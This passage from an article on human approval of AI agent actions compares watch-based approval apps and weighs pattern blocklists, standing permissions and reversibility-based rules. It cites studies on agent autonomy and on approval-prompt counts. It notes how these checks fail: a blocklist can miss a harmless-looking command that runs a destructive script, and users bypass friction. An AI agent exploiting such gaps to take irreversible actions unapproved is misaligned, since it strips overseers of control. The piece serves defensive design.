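For many coding commands this is a reasonable trade-off. Mistakenly approving a command that runs tests in an isolated copy of a project does little harm, and waiting an hour for the user to get to a desk would hold up the agent. Agent Approve also offers a restrictive policy that blocks more than 250 destructive patterns, so the most obviously dangerous commands never reach the watch. It splits up combined commands to avoid missing a dangerous one among safe ones.

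The design is much less suitable for irreversible actions. A list of patterns can miss a harmless-looking command that runs a destructive script, and the user then has to spot the danger on a small watch screen. Remembered decisions also carry the usual risk of standing permissions. This description of the features comes from the company's own announcement, which includes no test of how well people make decisions on a watch.

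*Greenlight AI*, a competing app, also advertises approvals from the watch in its App Store listing, but it offers temporary permissions that expire automatically, which limits the damage from a careless approval. Another competitor, *Orbiter Dev*, lists Face ID checks for approvals, but only in its paid version. A company should not buy an approval app for irreversible actions if the identity check is an extra that each user can leave off.

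### Does friction drive people to standing permissions?

One objection to the six requirements is that people will avoid them. If each approval takes two minutes, a busy finance lead will look for an "always allow" button, and the company will have less protection than if each approval took a single tap.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. This suggests that many of them replace approval with supervision. That is reasonable for code they can restore, but interrupting the agent is too late once a payment has gone out.

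The objection is convincing if the company applies the requirements to every action, but irreversible actions seem to be rare. In the same study, Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents made 1,000 calls a day would have eight irreversible actions to approve, which would take 16 minutes at two minutes each. The figure is uncertain because Claude classified the calls, and almost half of them came from software engineering. An agent that pays suppliers would have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

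Sorting actions by reversibility does not necessarily reduce the number of prompts either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs and counted the approval prompts that different rules would have produced. A simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes data would have produced 1,895 prompts, and their reversibility rule would have produced 1,904. Their rule requires approval for R2 actions, which someone can repair at a limited cost, as well as for R3 and R4 actions. A company that wants fewer interruptions should give R2 actions a budget, as the researchers also suggest, and keep the six requirements for R3 and R4.

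The company can also decide which standing permissions exist. The app should not offer "always allow" for irreversible actions or let individual approvers add it in their settings. Standing rules also gave weaker protection in Yan's experiment.

Even without the button, a finance lead who finds the app too slow might give a colleague their passcode or let the agent use the bank's website directly. The company should therefore make the necessary steps quick, for example by putting the supplier's old number one tap away, and track how people respond. If requests for standing permissions or payments outside the app increase after it adds a step, it should shorten that step or limit it to larger payments.
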